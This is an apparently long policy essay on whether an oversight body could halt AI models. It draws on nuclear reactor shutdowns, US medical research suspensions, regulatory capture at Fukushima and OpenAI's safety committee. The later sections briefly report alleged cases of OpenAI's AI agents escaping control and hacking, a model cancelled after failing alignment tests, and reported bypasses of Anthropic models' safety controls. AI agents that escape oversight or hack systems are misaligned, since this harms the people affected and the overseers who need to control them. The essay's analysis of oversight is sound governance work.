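The NRC behaved differently once the reactor was off. On 13 March 2002, within a week of learning about the hole, it sent FirstEnergy a letter setting out what it expected the company to do, including getting the NRC's approval before restarting. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy had to make extensive repairs and show that its managers no longer put production ahead of safety. When the NRC allowed a restart in March 2004, it required annual independent assessments of the plant's safety culture for five years.

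The evidence, now indisputable, explains much of the change. But the default had also changed, because in November the reactor would keep running unless the NRC acted, while in March it would stay off unless the NRC agreed to a restart. A body overseeing AI has the same advantage when a developer must wait for its approval.

### Shutdowns that regulators did order

The NRC has sometimes acted much faster. At a meeting on 8 March 1979, the operator of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania and its engineering firm told the agency about an error in a computer program used to design pipes that had to survive an earthquake. The next day the NRC learned that four other reactors had the same problem. Its reviewers checked some of the new calculations and found several pipes stressed beyond permitted limits. On 13 March, five days after the meeting, the NRC ordered all five reactors to shut down.

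Jack Devanney writes in *without regard to economic and social* that the order took just over 4 gigawatts of power offline. That is more than four times the output of Davis-Besse. Devanney, who thinks the NRC overreacted, puts the cost at roughly $350 million. In June Harold Denton (1979), who then ran the NRC's reactor office, told two members of the public that the agency was "mindful" of the economic hardship and was trying to avoid unnecessary delay. The NRC's chairman defended the order to Congress that month, saying nobody could be sure the plants would shut down safely in an earthquake.

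To restart, operators had to recalculate the stresses with an acceptable program and strengthen the pipes where necessary. Kenneke (1979), in *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, reported in April that this work was going much more slowly than planned. Maine Yankee was the first of the five reactors to have its order lifted, after 72 days, and the other four were still waiting in early June.

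A 1983 order is even closer to the Davis-Besse case. The NRC told the operators of five reactors to shut them down within 30 days and inspect their cooling pipes. The evidence came from other plants, as experts had told the commissioners about cracks at 11 or more other reactors, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*. An anonymous source told the news agency NZPA, in *N-reactors must close*, that the operators had turned down repeated requests to stop voluntarily. At Davis-Besse in 2001, the NRC had similar evidence and an operator that had offered to stop if asked, but it issued no order.

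The NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in March 1987 because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The equipment wasn't broken, so the company couldn't restart the plant by replacing a part or repeating a calculation. The first of the two reactors to restart had been off for about two years. In *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), GAO judged the NRC's handling of the restart reasonable but criticised the agency for having no restart criteria.

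France's regulator, ASN, faced a larger potential cost because nuclear plants supply most of the country's electricity. In October 2016 it gave the state-controlled utility EDF three months to stop five reactors and test steel parts that might contain too much carbon, which makes steel more brittle. Other reactors were already off for similar checks, and wholesale electricity prices rose sharply. Most of the affected reactors were running again within months. In September 2017 ASN ordered EDF to shut all four reactors at Tricastin because an earthquake might breach a canal embankment and flood the site. The reactors began restarting in December, after EDF reinforced the embankment.

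### What made an order likelier

The kind of evidence probably mattered more than cost in these decisions. In 1979 the NRC shut down four times as much capacity as it hesitated to shut down in 2001. Officials could check the 1979 calculations on paper, and at Peach Bottom they had reports of what the operators were doing. At Davis-Besse in 2001, they could confirm the fault only by stopping the reactor. Yet the 1983 order shows that the NRC could act on evidence from similar plants when it was willing to.

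An order was also less likely at Davis-Besse because the plant was due to refuel within months, so the two sides could bargain over dates. In 1979 no similar compromise was available, because waiting a few weeks would not have made the pipes any stronger. An AI developer will often be able to propose a compromise like the one at Davis-Besse, by promising to fix a fault in the next version and asking the overseer to leave the current one running until then.

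Before the 1990s, American power companies could pass most of the cost of a forced shutdown on to their customers. By 2001 their shareholders bore more of it, and the NRC had adopted a goal of reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden". Both changes would make operators fight shutdown orders harder and officials more hesitant to issue them, but ASN issued its orders despite the expense to EDF.

A regulator may find it hardest to order a shutdown when many plants share the same fault. After the discovery of serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the US Energy Department worried that other reactors might have it too. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the department's undersecretary, Robert Card, warned that losing half of the country's reactors for six months would almost double the demand for natural gas. "It can't be done," he said. An AI overseer would face the same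 difficulty if it found the same dangerous flaw in all the leading models.

The length of a stop depended largely on what the operator had to prove. When operators had to test steel, recalculate stresses or strengthen an embankment, the first reactors to restart were off for two or three months. Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse, whose operators also had to show that they had changed how they ran their plants, were off for about two years. Changing an organisation takes longer than repairing equipment, and it is harder to tell when the work is finished.

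None of these factors reliably predicts the NRC's decisions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* criticizes the agency for letting the two reactors at Diablo Canyon in California run with unresolved earthquake problems, although it had shut other sites for similar ones. GAO made the same complaint in 1987, when it found that the NRC had shut five operating plants in 25 years but had not shut others with similar problems. That count must use a narrow definition, since the 1979 and 1983 orders alone covered ten reactors. The Los Angeles Times article *Clear Rules for Closing Nuclear Plants Urged* reported GAO's advice. When GAO again recommended specific guidance in 2004, the NRC replied that its existing rules were sufficient in the vast majority of cases.

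Most of these cases were selected because a regulator issued an order that made the news. Nobody has published a count of the orders that regulators considered and then dropped, so we can't calculate how often they back down. Investigators looked into the draft order for Davis-Besse only because workers later found the hole. If the steel had been sound, the NRC's decision would have looked like a sensible compromise over seven weeks of electricity, and few people outside the agency would have heard of it.

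## Whether the power weakens when it is not used, judged by suspensions of medical research

An overseer that backs away from one halt may find the next one harder to order. Medical research in the United States is a good place to look for this because the federal office that protects research volunteers has had long quiet periods and one burst of shutdowns, between 1999 and 2001, when it stopped research at several leading universities. Such orders had become rare by 2023, when the office stopped federally funded research on people at a New York psychiatric hospital.

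### Two ways to stop a study

A US research ethics board, formally called an institutional review board (IRB), can suspend a study that breaks its requirements or causes unexpected serious harm. The institution's managers may not overrule the board, but *Types of Determinations* (Office for Human Research Protections, 2009) describes an official who cancelled or delayed a suspension after the board had voted for it.

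The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), has the wider power. An institution that wants HHS money for research on people must first give the office an assurance, a written promise to follow the federal rules. If the office suspends the assurance, all the institution's federally supported research on people has to stop, including studies that nobody has complained about. The office can also demand corrections without suspending anything.

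### Duke's five months of warnings

Until 2000 a small unit inside the National Institutes of Health (NIH) did this work, although NIH also funded much of the research. The Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) recounts that in June 1998 the HHS inspector general warned that "the effectiveness of IRBs is in jeopardy". The boards had begun as volunteer committees for a much smaller research effort and now had too much work and too little money. According to *Astralcodexten IRB history error*, a forum post that reconstructs the timeline, the unit's head, Gary Ellis, responded by sharply increasing enforcement.

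The unit's staff visited Duke University Medical Center in December 1998. The Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, reported that the staff found board meetings without enough members for a valid vote, inconsistent records and a conflict of interest, because the director of grants and contracts sat on the board. The staff also told Duke that it did too much research for a single board. Duke submitted two plans to fix the problems, and the unit rejected both. On 10 May 1999 it barred the centre from enrolling people in research. About 2,000 experiments stopped, though researchers continued studies that gave patients essential treatment.

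Duke then set up a task force, which took a new plan to federal officials that Thursday. The unit lifted the ban on Friday, four days after imposing it. Duke agreed to create a second board by 1 June, send quarterly progress reports and re-review studies it had approved at several meetings that year.

Duke had promised in four days what it had failed to arrange in five months, so the warnings had evidently not worked as a threat. Duke had little reason to expect a halt, since the unit had never suspended research at a major academic centre. One Duke researcher, Redford Williams, wished that officials had told the university, "You have to do this now-or else". His remark suggests a simpler explanation, that the unit had failed to make the threat clear. Duke's chancellor for health affairs said the centre had done what it thought appropriate but should have done it faster.

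Within a year of the Duke shutdown, the unit and the FDA had stopped some or all clinical research at seven other centres, which gave universities good reason to take inspections seriously. Ernest Prentice, a consultant to the federal office, told PBS's *Research Halt* that two of the ten investigations he had joined had ended in a shutdown. That 20% rate is twice the 10% risk at which the developer of the hypothetical Heron would pay for a repair, but the institutions he visited were already under suspicion.

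### The shutdown at Johns Hopkins

Ellen Roche, a 24-year-old laboratory technician, was a healthy volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. Researchers had her inhale hexamethonium, a chemical doctors once used against high blood pressure, and she died about a month later, on 2 June 2001. By then OHRP had replaced the old unit and moved out of NIH. It sent five staff, three consultants and an FDA representative to Hopkins for three days in July, and suspended the university's assurance the day after they finished.

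The Office for Human Research Protections (2001) found that neither the researchers nor the board had obtained published evidence linking hexamethonium to lung damage, though a routine database search would have turned it up. The supplier had labelled the chemical for laboratory use only, but the consent form called it a "medication". The first volunteer to inhale it had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days. The researchers did not report this promptly, and they gave the chemical to others before the symptoms had cleared.

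The inspectors also found that Hopkins's boards never discussed most new proposals at a full meeting, and that the medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. Prentice told PBS that these wider failings, and not necessarily Roche's death, were the reason for stopping everything.

The order covered about 2,400 experiments involving 15,000 people. Researchers could continue with a person already enrolled only if this was in that person's best interests, and they needed advance permission to enrol anyone new. An exemption like this makes a broad halt easier to order because it removes the most harmful consequence. An overseer could suspend Heron on similar terms, for example by letting hospitals finish operations they had already planned with it.

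Edward Miller, the dean of Hopkins's medical school, called the measures "draconian" and said that only one healthy volunteer had died there in more than a century of trials. He contacted the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, who replied the next morning. Miller also complained that the office had not responded in the seven months since Hopkins answered its earlier criticisms in December 2000.

On 22 July, three days after the suspension, the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) accepted Hopkins's plan and reinstated the assurance with restrictions. It admitted that it had not yet answered the December reply, but said it had learned only from the visit how little the boards discussed. It also refused to change the findings that Hopkins disputed. Hopkins had to add a board, train board members and researchers, and report every month.

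The halt lasted longer than three days for some studies. A study could restart at once if a full board had individually discussed and approved it within the past year, or if its risk was low enough for a quicker form of review and it had properly passed one. All other studies stayed suspended until a full board had individually discussed and approved them. The boards had skipped that step for most studies, so many must have waited considerably longer. It's impossible to say whether Thompson's involvement sped up the reinstatement.

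### Fewer investigations after 2002

The office's published activity figures don't include a count of suspensions, so the best measure of its enforcement is how often it investigates. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *OHRP Generally Conducted Its Compliance Activities Independently* (2017) gives yearly figures from 2000 to 2015, grouped here into four-year periods. An evaluation is a formal investigation, and incident reports are notices that institutions must send about serious problems, including suspensions by their own boards.

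| Period | Allegations received | Allegations that led to an evaluation | Share | Incident reports closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 487 | 195 | 40% | 1,054 |
| 2004–2007 | 522 | 92 | 18% | 1,508 |
| 2008–2011 | 505 | 29 | 6% | 3,489 |
| 2012–2015 | 456 | 22 | 5% | 4,241 |

The Office for Human Research Protections ends each evaluation with a public letter describing its findings. It issued 146 letters in 2002 and 16 in 2010, and it lists none for 2021. Its active cases fell from 17 in early fiscal 2019 to three in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to its *DCO Activity Data*. Complaints about research on people rose from 44 in fiscal 2023 to 128 in fiscal 2025, while active cases fell from 13 to two.

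Routine inspections are also rare. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that one HHS agency aims for three or four a year. The agency is evidently OHRP, which completed between one and six a year from 2002 to 2015. By GAO's count, 1,641 American organisations had boards under OHRP's oversight in 2021, so visiting them all at four a year would take about 410 years.

Yet the Office for Human Research Protections did order another sweeping halt, at the New York State Psychiatric Institute in June 2023. A participant in a depression trial there had died by suicide in 2021. The institute reported serious noncompliance to the office that August and suspended the responsible scientist's research within months of the death, according to The Transmitter. *HHS suspends research at New York psychiatric hospital*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the federal order halted 417 studies.

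The office stopped research at Hopkins 47 days after Roche's death, but took about 22 months after the New York institute's report to stop research there. The second case was less urgent because the scientist's own studies had already stopped. Still, if the institute's whole system for protecting volunteers was unsafe in 2023, it may well have been unsafe for much of those 22 months.

### Why the office investigated less

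There's little evidence that better compliance explains the decline. Allegations fell by only 6% between the first and last periods in the table, while evaluations fell by 89%. *Ohrp Compliance Oversight Letters*, a review by the office, found fewer violations between 2002 and 2007 than in the previous four years, but an office that investigates less will also find fewer violations. When the inspector general asked about the decline, the office cited limited resources and a wish to focus on broad policy questions.

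Some of the later decline occurred because more allegations fell outside the office's jurisdiction, which covers privately funded research only at institutions that volunteer for it. The share outside its jurisdiction rose from 10% in 2006 to 54% in 2015. Of the remaining allegations, the office evaluated about 15% in 2006 and 24% in 2015. But 2015 was unusual, with fewer than half the normal number of allegations. If 54% had also been outside its jurisdiction in 2014, the office would have evaluated about 8% of the rest. None of this explains the steepest part of the decline, which started from 62% of all allegations in 2000.

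Fear of a backlash affected the office later. In 2013 it found that a trial of treatments for premature babies had not properly told parents about the risks. NIH, which had funded the trial, pressed the office to reverse the finding, and NIH's director co-wrote an article disagreeing with it. The office stood by the finding but suspended its demand for corrective action. The HHS Office of Inspector General thought the dispute may have made the office more cautious. In one later case, the office asked its superiors for permission before requesting documents from NIH, and in April 2017 it still did not have the documents.

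That dispute can't have caused a decline that was almost complete by 2011. Anger over the earlier shutdowns might have contributed, since Ellis's campaign had alienated many researchers and he left in June 2000. But the office shut down research at Hopkins a year after he left, so it was still willing to suspend research then.

Lost capacity explains part of the decline. The compliance staff shrank from as many as eight people to four, who were responsible for more than 13,000 research institutions. A site visit takes four to six people, so one visit could occupy the whole division. The office's budget had stayed at roughly $6.9 million a year since 2000 while prices rose. But halving the staff doesn't by itself explain why evaluations fell by nearly 90%. In 2011, a spokeswoman for the office also denied that shortages of money or staff had affected its oversight.

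The office also came to see its role as mainly educational and chose to settle more complaints by contacting the institution directly. In one case, a surgeon had performed experimental operations without a board's approval. After the office contacted the institution, it confirmed the complaint, sent the surgeon for training and made him withdraw a publication. The office published no letter because it never opened an evaluation.

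Michael Carome, who signed the Hopkins letters and later joined the campaign group Public Citizen, harshly criticized this approach in *Outrage of the Month* (2017). He argued that the office had taught institutions that it was unlikely to investigate even serious violations. He was defending methods he had once used, but the figures support his claim that an investigation was unlikely. They don't show whether institutions became more careless as a result.

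### How disuse could weaken the power

Whether disuse makes a threat less believable depends on whether anyone has broken the rules in the meantime. Suppose Heron's developer knows of five serious violations by AI companies, one of which led to a halt. It might put the chance of a halt at 20%. If nobody breaks the rules for the next ten years, it has no reason to change that estimate. If five more violations go unpunished, the estimate falls to 10%, and Heron's repair stops being worthwhile. After another ten unpunished violations, it falls to 5%. A single new halt would then raise it only to two in 21, or 9.5%.

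This explains how Daniels and Braithwaite can both be right about unused powers. It also shows the drawback of private settlements. The surgeon's institution knew that the office had acted, but other institutions could not tell his case from one the office had ignored. A government body overseeing many AI developers would face the same problem. Secrecy is less of a problem for OpenAI's committee, because the only company it oversees knows about every delay it has requested.

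The evidence that targets stop believing in an unused power is mixed. Duke's slow response in 1999 fits the idea, but the New York institute voluntarily paused all its studies on people in mid-June 2023, before the federal order. It may have done so because investigators were already examining it, which would mean that a visible investigation can make an unused power credible again. Institutions have also continued to send the office about a thousand incident reports a year, even though it seldom opens an investigation in response.

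An overseer could also lose the skills it needs. At Hopkins, the office learned how bad things were only by reading files, interviewing people and listening to recordings of meetings. Staff who rarely make site visits get less practice at this work, and the cuts left fewer people to pass on what they knew. But there's no sign that the office forgot how to inspect. GAO found that the office's teams now have eight to ten members, who examine 30 to 50 studies and sit in on board meetings.

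Old precedents may be less useful in defending a new order. In 2001 Prentice could say that the Hopkins shutdown was consistent with what the office had done elsewhere. An official defending a broad halt today would have fewer recent examples to cite, and HHS has substantially revised the underlying rules since 2001. This weakening is plausible, but there is no known case of the office dropping a suspension because its precedents were too old.

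A suspension may also seem more exceptional after a long gap. One bioethicist called the Duke suspension "the nuclear bomb of enforcement", and The New York Times described the 2023 halt as rare. But frequent use didn't make the power seem ordinary. Hopkins was outraged even though the office and its predecessor had by then restricted or suspended nearly a dozen academic institutions.

Outside events prompted the office to act. The burst of enforcement followed an inspector general's criticism, and the halts at Hopkins and in New York followed deaths. An overseer that waits for a scandal can still order a halt, but only after volunteers have faced the danger.

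### Whether the boards became too cautious

The shutdowns may also have frightened review boards into delaying harmless research. In his 2023 review of the book *From Oversight to Overkill*, Scott Alexander blames Ellis for shutting down every study at Hopkins to look tough. *Astralcodexten IRB history error* points out that this mixes up two periods, because Ellis had left a year before Roche died. The mistake doesn't refute the wider claim, and the Institute of Medicine confirms that the shutdowns made administrators pay more attention to their boards than they had in two decades.

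The evidence from Hopkins is mixed. In October 2001 the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) reviewed what the boards had done since the suspension. It praised the recent reviews by the board that had approved Roche's study. But some of the medical school's boards were still approving studies without having the full plan. One member thought a consent form was inaccurate but said "it's not worth holding up the study to fix it". Another board approved cancer trials with no cancer specialist present.

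These boards were hardly overcautious. They probably had hundreds of suspended studies to review, and the restart conditions gave them a reason to hurry. Their records, however, had gone from too sparse to too detailed. A medical school that had no minutes for most of its meetings was now producing word-for-word transcripts, and the office suggested that it consider alternatives. The restart conditions required minutes documenting an individual review and a vote for each study, and such minutes are much easier to check than the quality of a discussion. An AI overseer that required a developer to file safety reports before restarting a model could likewise get longer reports without getting a safer model.

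The national figures are inconclusive. Incident reports roughly quadrupled between the first and last periods in the table, which could mean that institutions had started reporting trivial problems to protect themselves. But the office closed fewer reports in each of 2004 and 2005 than in 2000, and the number rose steeply only from 2006, when investigations were already much rarer. The office attributes the increase to its own guidance and training. The figures count reports by the year the office closed them, so a backlog could have hidden an earlier rise.

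University boards took an average of 44 days to approve a study needing full review in 2017 and 2018, compared with 25 days at government boards, according to a RAND study cited by GAO. Without similar figures from before 1999, we can't tell how much of the delay came from the shutdowns. Independent boards, which review studies for outside clients, work under the same federal rules. Two of them told GAO that approval took about three weeks, while two boards attached to institutions said about 18 weeks. That suggests the rules alone don't make boards slow, though a university has far more research to lose in a shutdown than an independent board does.

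The people GAO interviewed said university boards are slower because they meet less often, rely on busy volunteers and have less money for staff. They also said some boards try to improve a study's design as well as check its safety, which takes longer but may protect participants better. GAO found that neither HHS agency had examined how well boards protect people, so we don't know whether the slower reviews made research safer.

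## Who influences the decision to halt

The independent review boards that approve studies in about three weeks get their income from the companies whose research they review. A sponsor that dislikes a board's decisions can take its next study elsewhere, which can affect the board's judgment even without a bribe.

Capture can lead an overseer to serve a company or a political patron instead of its mandate. The economist George Stigler, who made the idea famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), worried less about lenient regulators than about ones that protect established companies from new competitors. A captured AI overseer with a halt power might do either, by letting a favoured developer release a dangerous model or by blocking a rival's safe one.

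Money is the most obvious source of influence, for example when a developer pays the overseer's fees or the overseer's members own shares in the developer. Career incentives act more slowly, because an official who hopes to join a developer in three years has reason not to make enemies there. An overseer that can't test models itself depends on the developer's information, so the developer can influence the decision by choosing what to test and report. Overseers and developers who have worked on the same problems for years may also share an outlook, and the overseers may sincerely believe that the company's engineers have the risk under control. Politicians can also apply pressure, such as a minister who wants to help a national champion or punish a critic.

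A safeguard against one kind of influence may not protect against another. For example, an oversight body whose members own no shares in the developer can still be misled by the developer's test results.

### One decision or many

A halt-only body can serve a developer by doing nothing. An official who decides not to object may leave no document, whereas one who cancels a fine or weakens a condition usually does leave one. When a regulator makes a hundred small decisions a year, outsiders may also notice that it fined one company for a fault it excused in another, but they have little to compare when a committee reviews one company's models every few months.

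The developer doesn't need to win over a majority either. Suppose a committee of five needs three votes for a halt, and each member has a 70% chance of voting to halt a dangerous model, independently of the others. The chance of a halt is then 84%. If one member will never vote for a halt, three of the other four must do so, and the chance falls to 65%. With two such members, the other three must all agree, and the chance is

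0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34,

or 34%. Real members are not independent, because they read the same reports. A misleading report could therefore sway all five at once.

On the other hand, outsiders can watch one big decision more easily than a hundred small ones. The launch of a leading AI model is news, and a committee member who expects journalists to ask who approved it has reason to be careful. Few people would read a hundred technical exemptions. Davis-Besse showed, however, that outsiders can only watch a decision they know about.

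### The regulator before Fukushima

An independent commission of Japan's parliament made the best-known official finding of regulatory capture. The commission, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, investigated the March 2011 meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In July 2012 it called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO).

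The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between regulating and promoting it. The agency also knew less about the plants than their owners did. By 2006 both the agency and TEPCO knew that a tsunami as high as the plant's site could cut off all the plant's electricity. The agency also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but did not clearly instruct the company to act.

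A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had decided in 1993 that plants didn't need to prepare for a long blackout. It asked the power companies to write the justification. The companies opposed stricter rules partly because the rules might force existing reactors to stop and help opponents who were suing the companies. The regulators had their own reason to agree, since a stricter rule would have implied that the plants they had already approved weren't safe enough.

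In 2000, an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors for General Electric told the government about falsified records. Officials passed his name to TEPCO, and the scandal became public only two years later. In November 2002, the agency suspended one of the Fukushima reactors for a year because TEPCO had falsified a safety test. In this case, capture delayed a halt, but the agency still ordered one, apparently because the public was watching.

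The commission had documents and testimony to support its finding, but it was explaining the disaster in hindsight. What an independent regulator would have prevented is less clear. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled 3–1 that the state wasn't liable for the accident, because the tsunami was so much larger than forecast that the sea wall officials might have required would probably not have stopped it. Better preparation for a long blackout might still have helped.

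### Review boards that sponsors pay

Sponsors of medical research can choose who reviews their studies. GAO's 2023 audit of review boards found that independent boards handled 48% of reviews of research on new drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. The audit doesn't show whether these boards are more lenient.

GAO ran a more direct test in 2009. Its investigators invented a company and a gel for surgeons to pour into patients after an operation, then sent a proposal to test the gel to three independent review boards. Two rejected it. The third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously. Congressional investigators found that Coast had rejected only one of 356 proposals in five years. Coast closed soon after the test became public.

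All three boards depended on fees from sponsors, so the fees alone don't explain Coast's decision. The greater danger may be that a sponsor can look for a lenient board. If one board in three would approve a bad study, a sponsor that tries three boards chosen at random has about a 70% chance of getting approval. We don't know how often sponsors do this. The FDA considered requiring sponsors to disclose earlier refusals, but dropped the idea in 2006 because it had found little sign of a widespread problem. Boards that don't depend on sponsors' fees also make serious mistakes, as Johns Hopkins's own board did when it approved the study in which Ellen Roche died.

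### How independent OpenAI's committee is

OpenAI can't take its models to a different safety committee, but the committee's members have close ties to the company. According to SecurityWeek's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, the committee had four members in November 2025, and all except the chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. In October 2025, the Delaware Department of Justice announced terms that keep the committee within the nonprofit and gave OpenAI a year to have at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, who don't sit on the company's board.

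Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 appears to have met that requirement a few weeks early, since he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. If the earlier members have kept their seats, three of the committee's five members still sit on both boards. The overlap has some benefit, because a director who attends both sets of meetings knows more about the company and can argue for safety in both. But the same director also helps oversee the company's growth. Company directors must set stockholders' interests aside on safety questions, but nobody can check what a director was thinking about.

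Christiano's position shows how hard it is to find experts with no ties. He used to work at OpenAI, and he is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself at CAISI from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He has published doubts about the whole industry's safety, so he is unlikely to be captured through a shared outlook.

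In late 2025 the part-time committee had no permanent staff, though it could call on the company's employees. The Foundation did not mention new staff when it announced Christiano's appointment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns on AI policy, told the reporter who profiled Kolter that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire people, but that the commitments could turn out to be "just the words on paper".

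The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends heavily on what the company gives it. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions. The company has therefore usually formed a view before the committee considers the question.

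In 2026, the committee had more reason to worry about the information it received. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Around the start of October, the company fired three safety employees, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

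Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies a week later. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside research group OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He said the company told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including breaches of its rules on handling information. OpenAI's reply did not link the firings to METR or to the investigation.

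Both sides have an interest in their own version, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its specific reasons. Whichever version is right, some concerns will never reach the committee if employees believe they could lose their jobs for raising them.

Outside testers could be a second source of information. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups, including METR, that will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", which concern assessors' money and careers. But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears to give assessors much more restricted access than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI also runs the programme, so it helps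 decide what its assessors see.

Even a state government may have trouble getting information from OpenAI. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that he had secured concessions to ensure that safety came first. Thirteen months later he sued the company and the Foundation over the summer's hacks. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of withholding details of the full set of incidents.

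A court has yet to test these allegations. A company may also tell its own directors things that it would fight to keep from a prosecutor. Kolter is entitled to the same safety information as the directors, but that doesn't include anything the directors haven't been told.

Because the committee's proceedings are confidential, outsiders can't easily tell how it uses what it knows. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reported that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model and that Kolter hadn't commented publicly on the summer's incidents by early September 2026. Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described the decision as "seemingly unilateral" and attributed the explanation for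 it to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The committee may have pressed for the cancellation, approved it or only heard about it.

None of this proves that the committee has been captured. Not For Private Gain quoted trial testimony in which Kolter described two formal requests by the committee to delay models, which is some evidence against capture. Christiano wrote when he joined that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, outsiders can't yet tell whether the committee is independent or captured.

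### A halt that punishes or favours a company

Too much willingness to halt can be as serious a sign of capture as too little. A government that dislikes a company can block its model and call the decision a safety measure. It can also favour a company by halting a competitor's model.

This suspicion followed the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

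Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways to bypass its models' safety controls, but it called the weaknesses minor and said they were also present in other companies' models. Export control letters of this kind are not new, but Just Security considered the breadth of this one unprecedented. Some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic, because the Department of War had already designated it a supply-chain risk in February.

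Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. Members asked him about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He said CAISI does such assessments for the department. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models, so even if the report is true, it doesn't establish a simple motive for Amazon.

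Kessler also said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve a private letter telling a company that it needs a licence. As a result, fewer officials could object to a bad order or explain later why an order was justified.

The public evidence fits both explanations. If other models had the same weakness, restricting only Anthropic's looks like punishment. But if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were much more capable, the same weakness would be more dangerous in them, so it would make sense to restrict them first. The Lawfare analysis of October 2026 reports that OpenAI also limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which is some evidence that officials were not interested only in Anthropic. A published comparison of the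 models would help show which explanation is right.

Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a supposedly voluntary framework. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow it. Daniels would recognise this as a drastic power that works through fear. The June order made the threat credible, but with no published trigger, a developer can't be sure whether it has to fix its model or please the administration.

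Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

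### Remedies and the evidence for them

Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department publish guidance on the threat, how to remove it and whether other models might have similar weaknesses. Published reasons would make it easier to distinguish a safety order from a punishment. Most of the evidence for this remedy shows what goes wrong without it. For example, GAO couldn't judge the Davis-Besse decision because the regulator had recorded so little. A rule requiring published reasons would have to cover decisions not to halt as well, to expose a body that is too friendly to a developer. Someone would also have to enforce the rule. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to.

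Fixed terms protect members from losing their seats over an unpopular decision. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The conditions that Delaware published set no fixed term for committee members, though the state must get advance notice of significant changes in governance. The protection a fixed term gives also depends on how well the law enforces it. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, four years before his term was due to end.

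Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 with a more independent body whose commissioners serve five-year terms. The new regulator also restricted its staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because an active fault might lie beneath it, the first such refusal under the new rules. The refusal is encouraging evidence for the reforms as a whole, but Fukushima had also changed public opinion, so the fixed terms may have contributed little.

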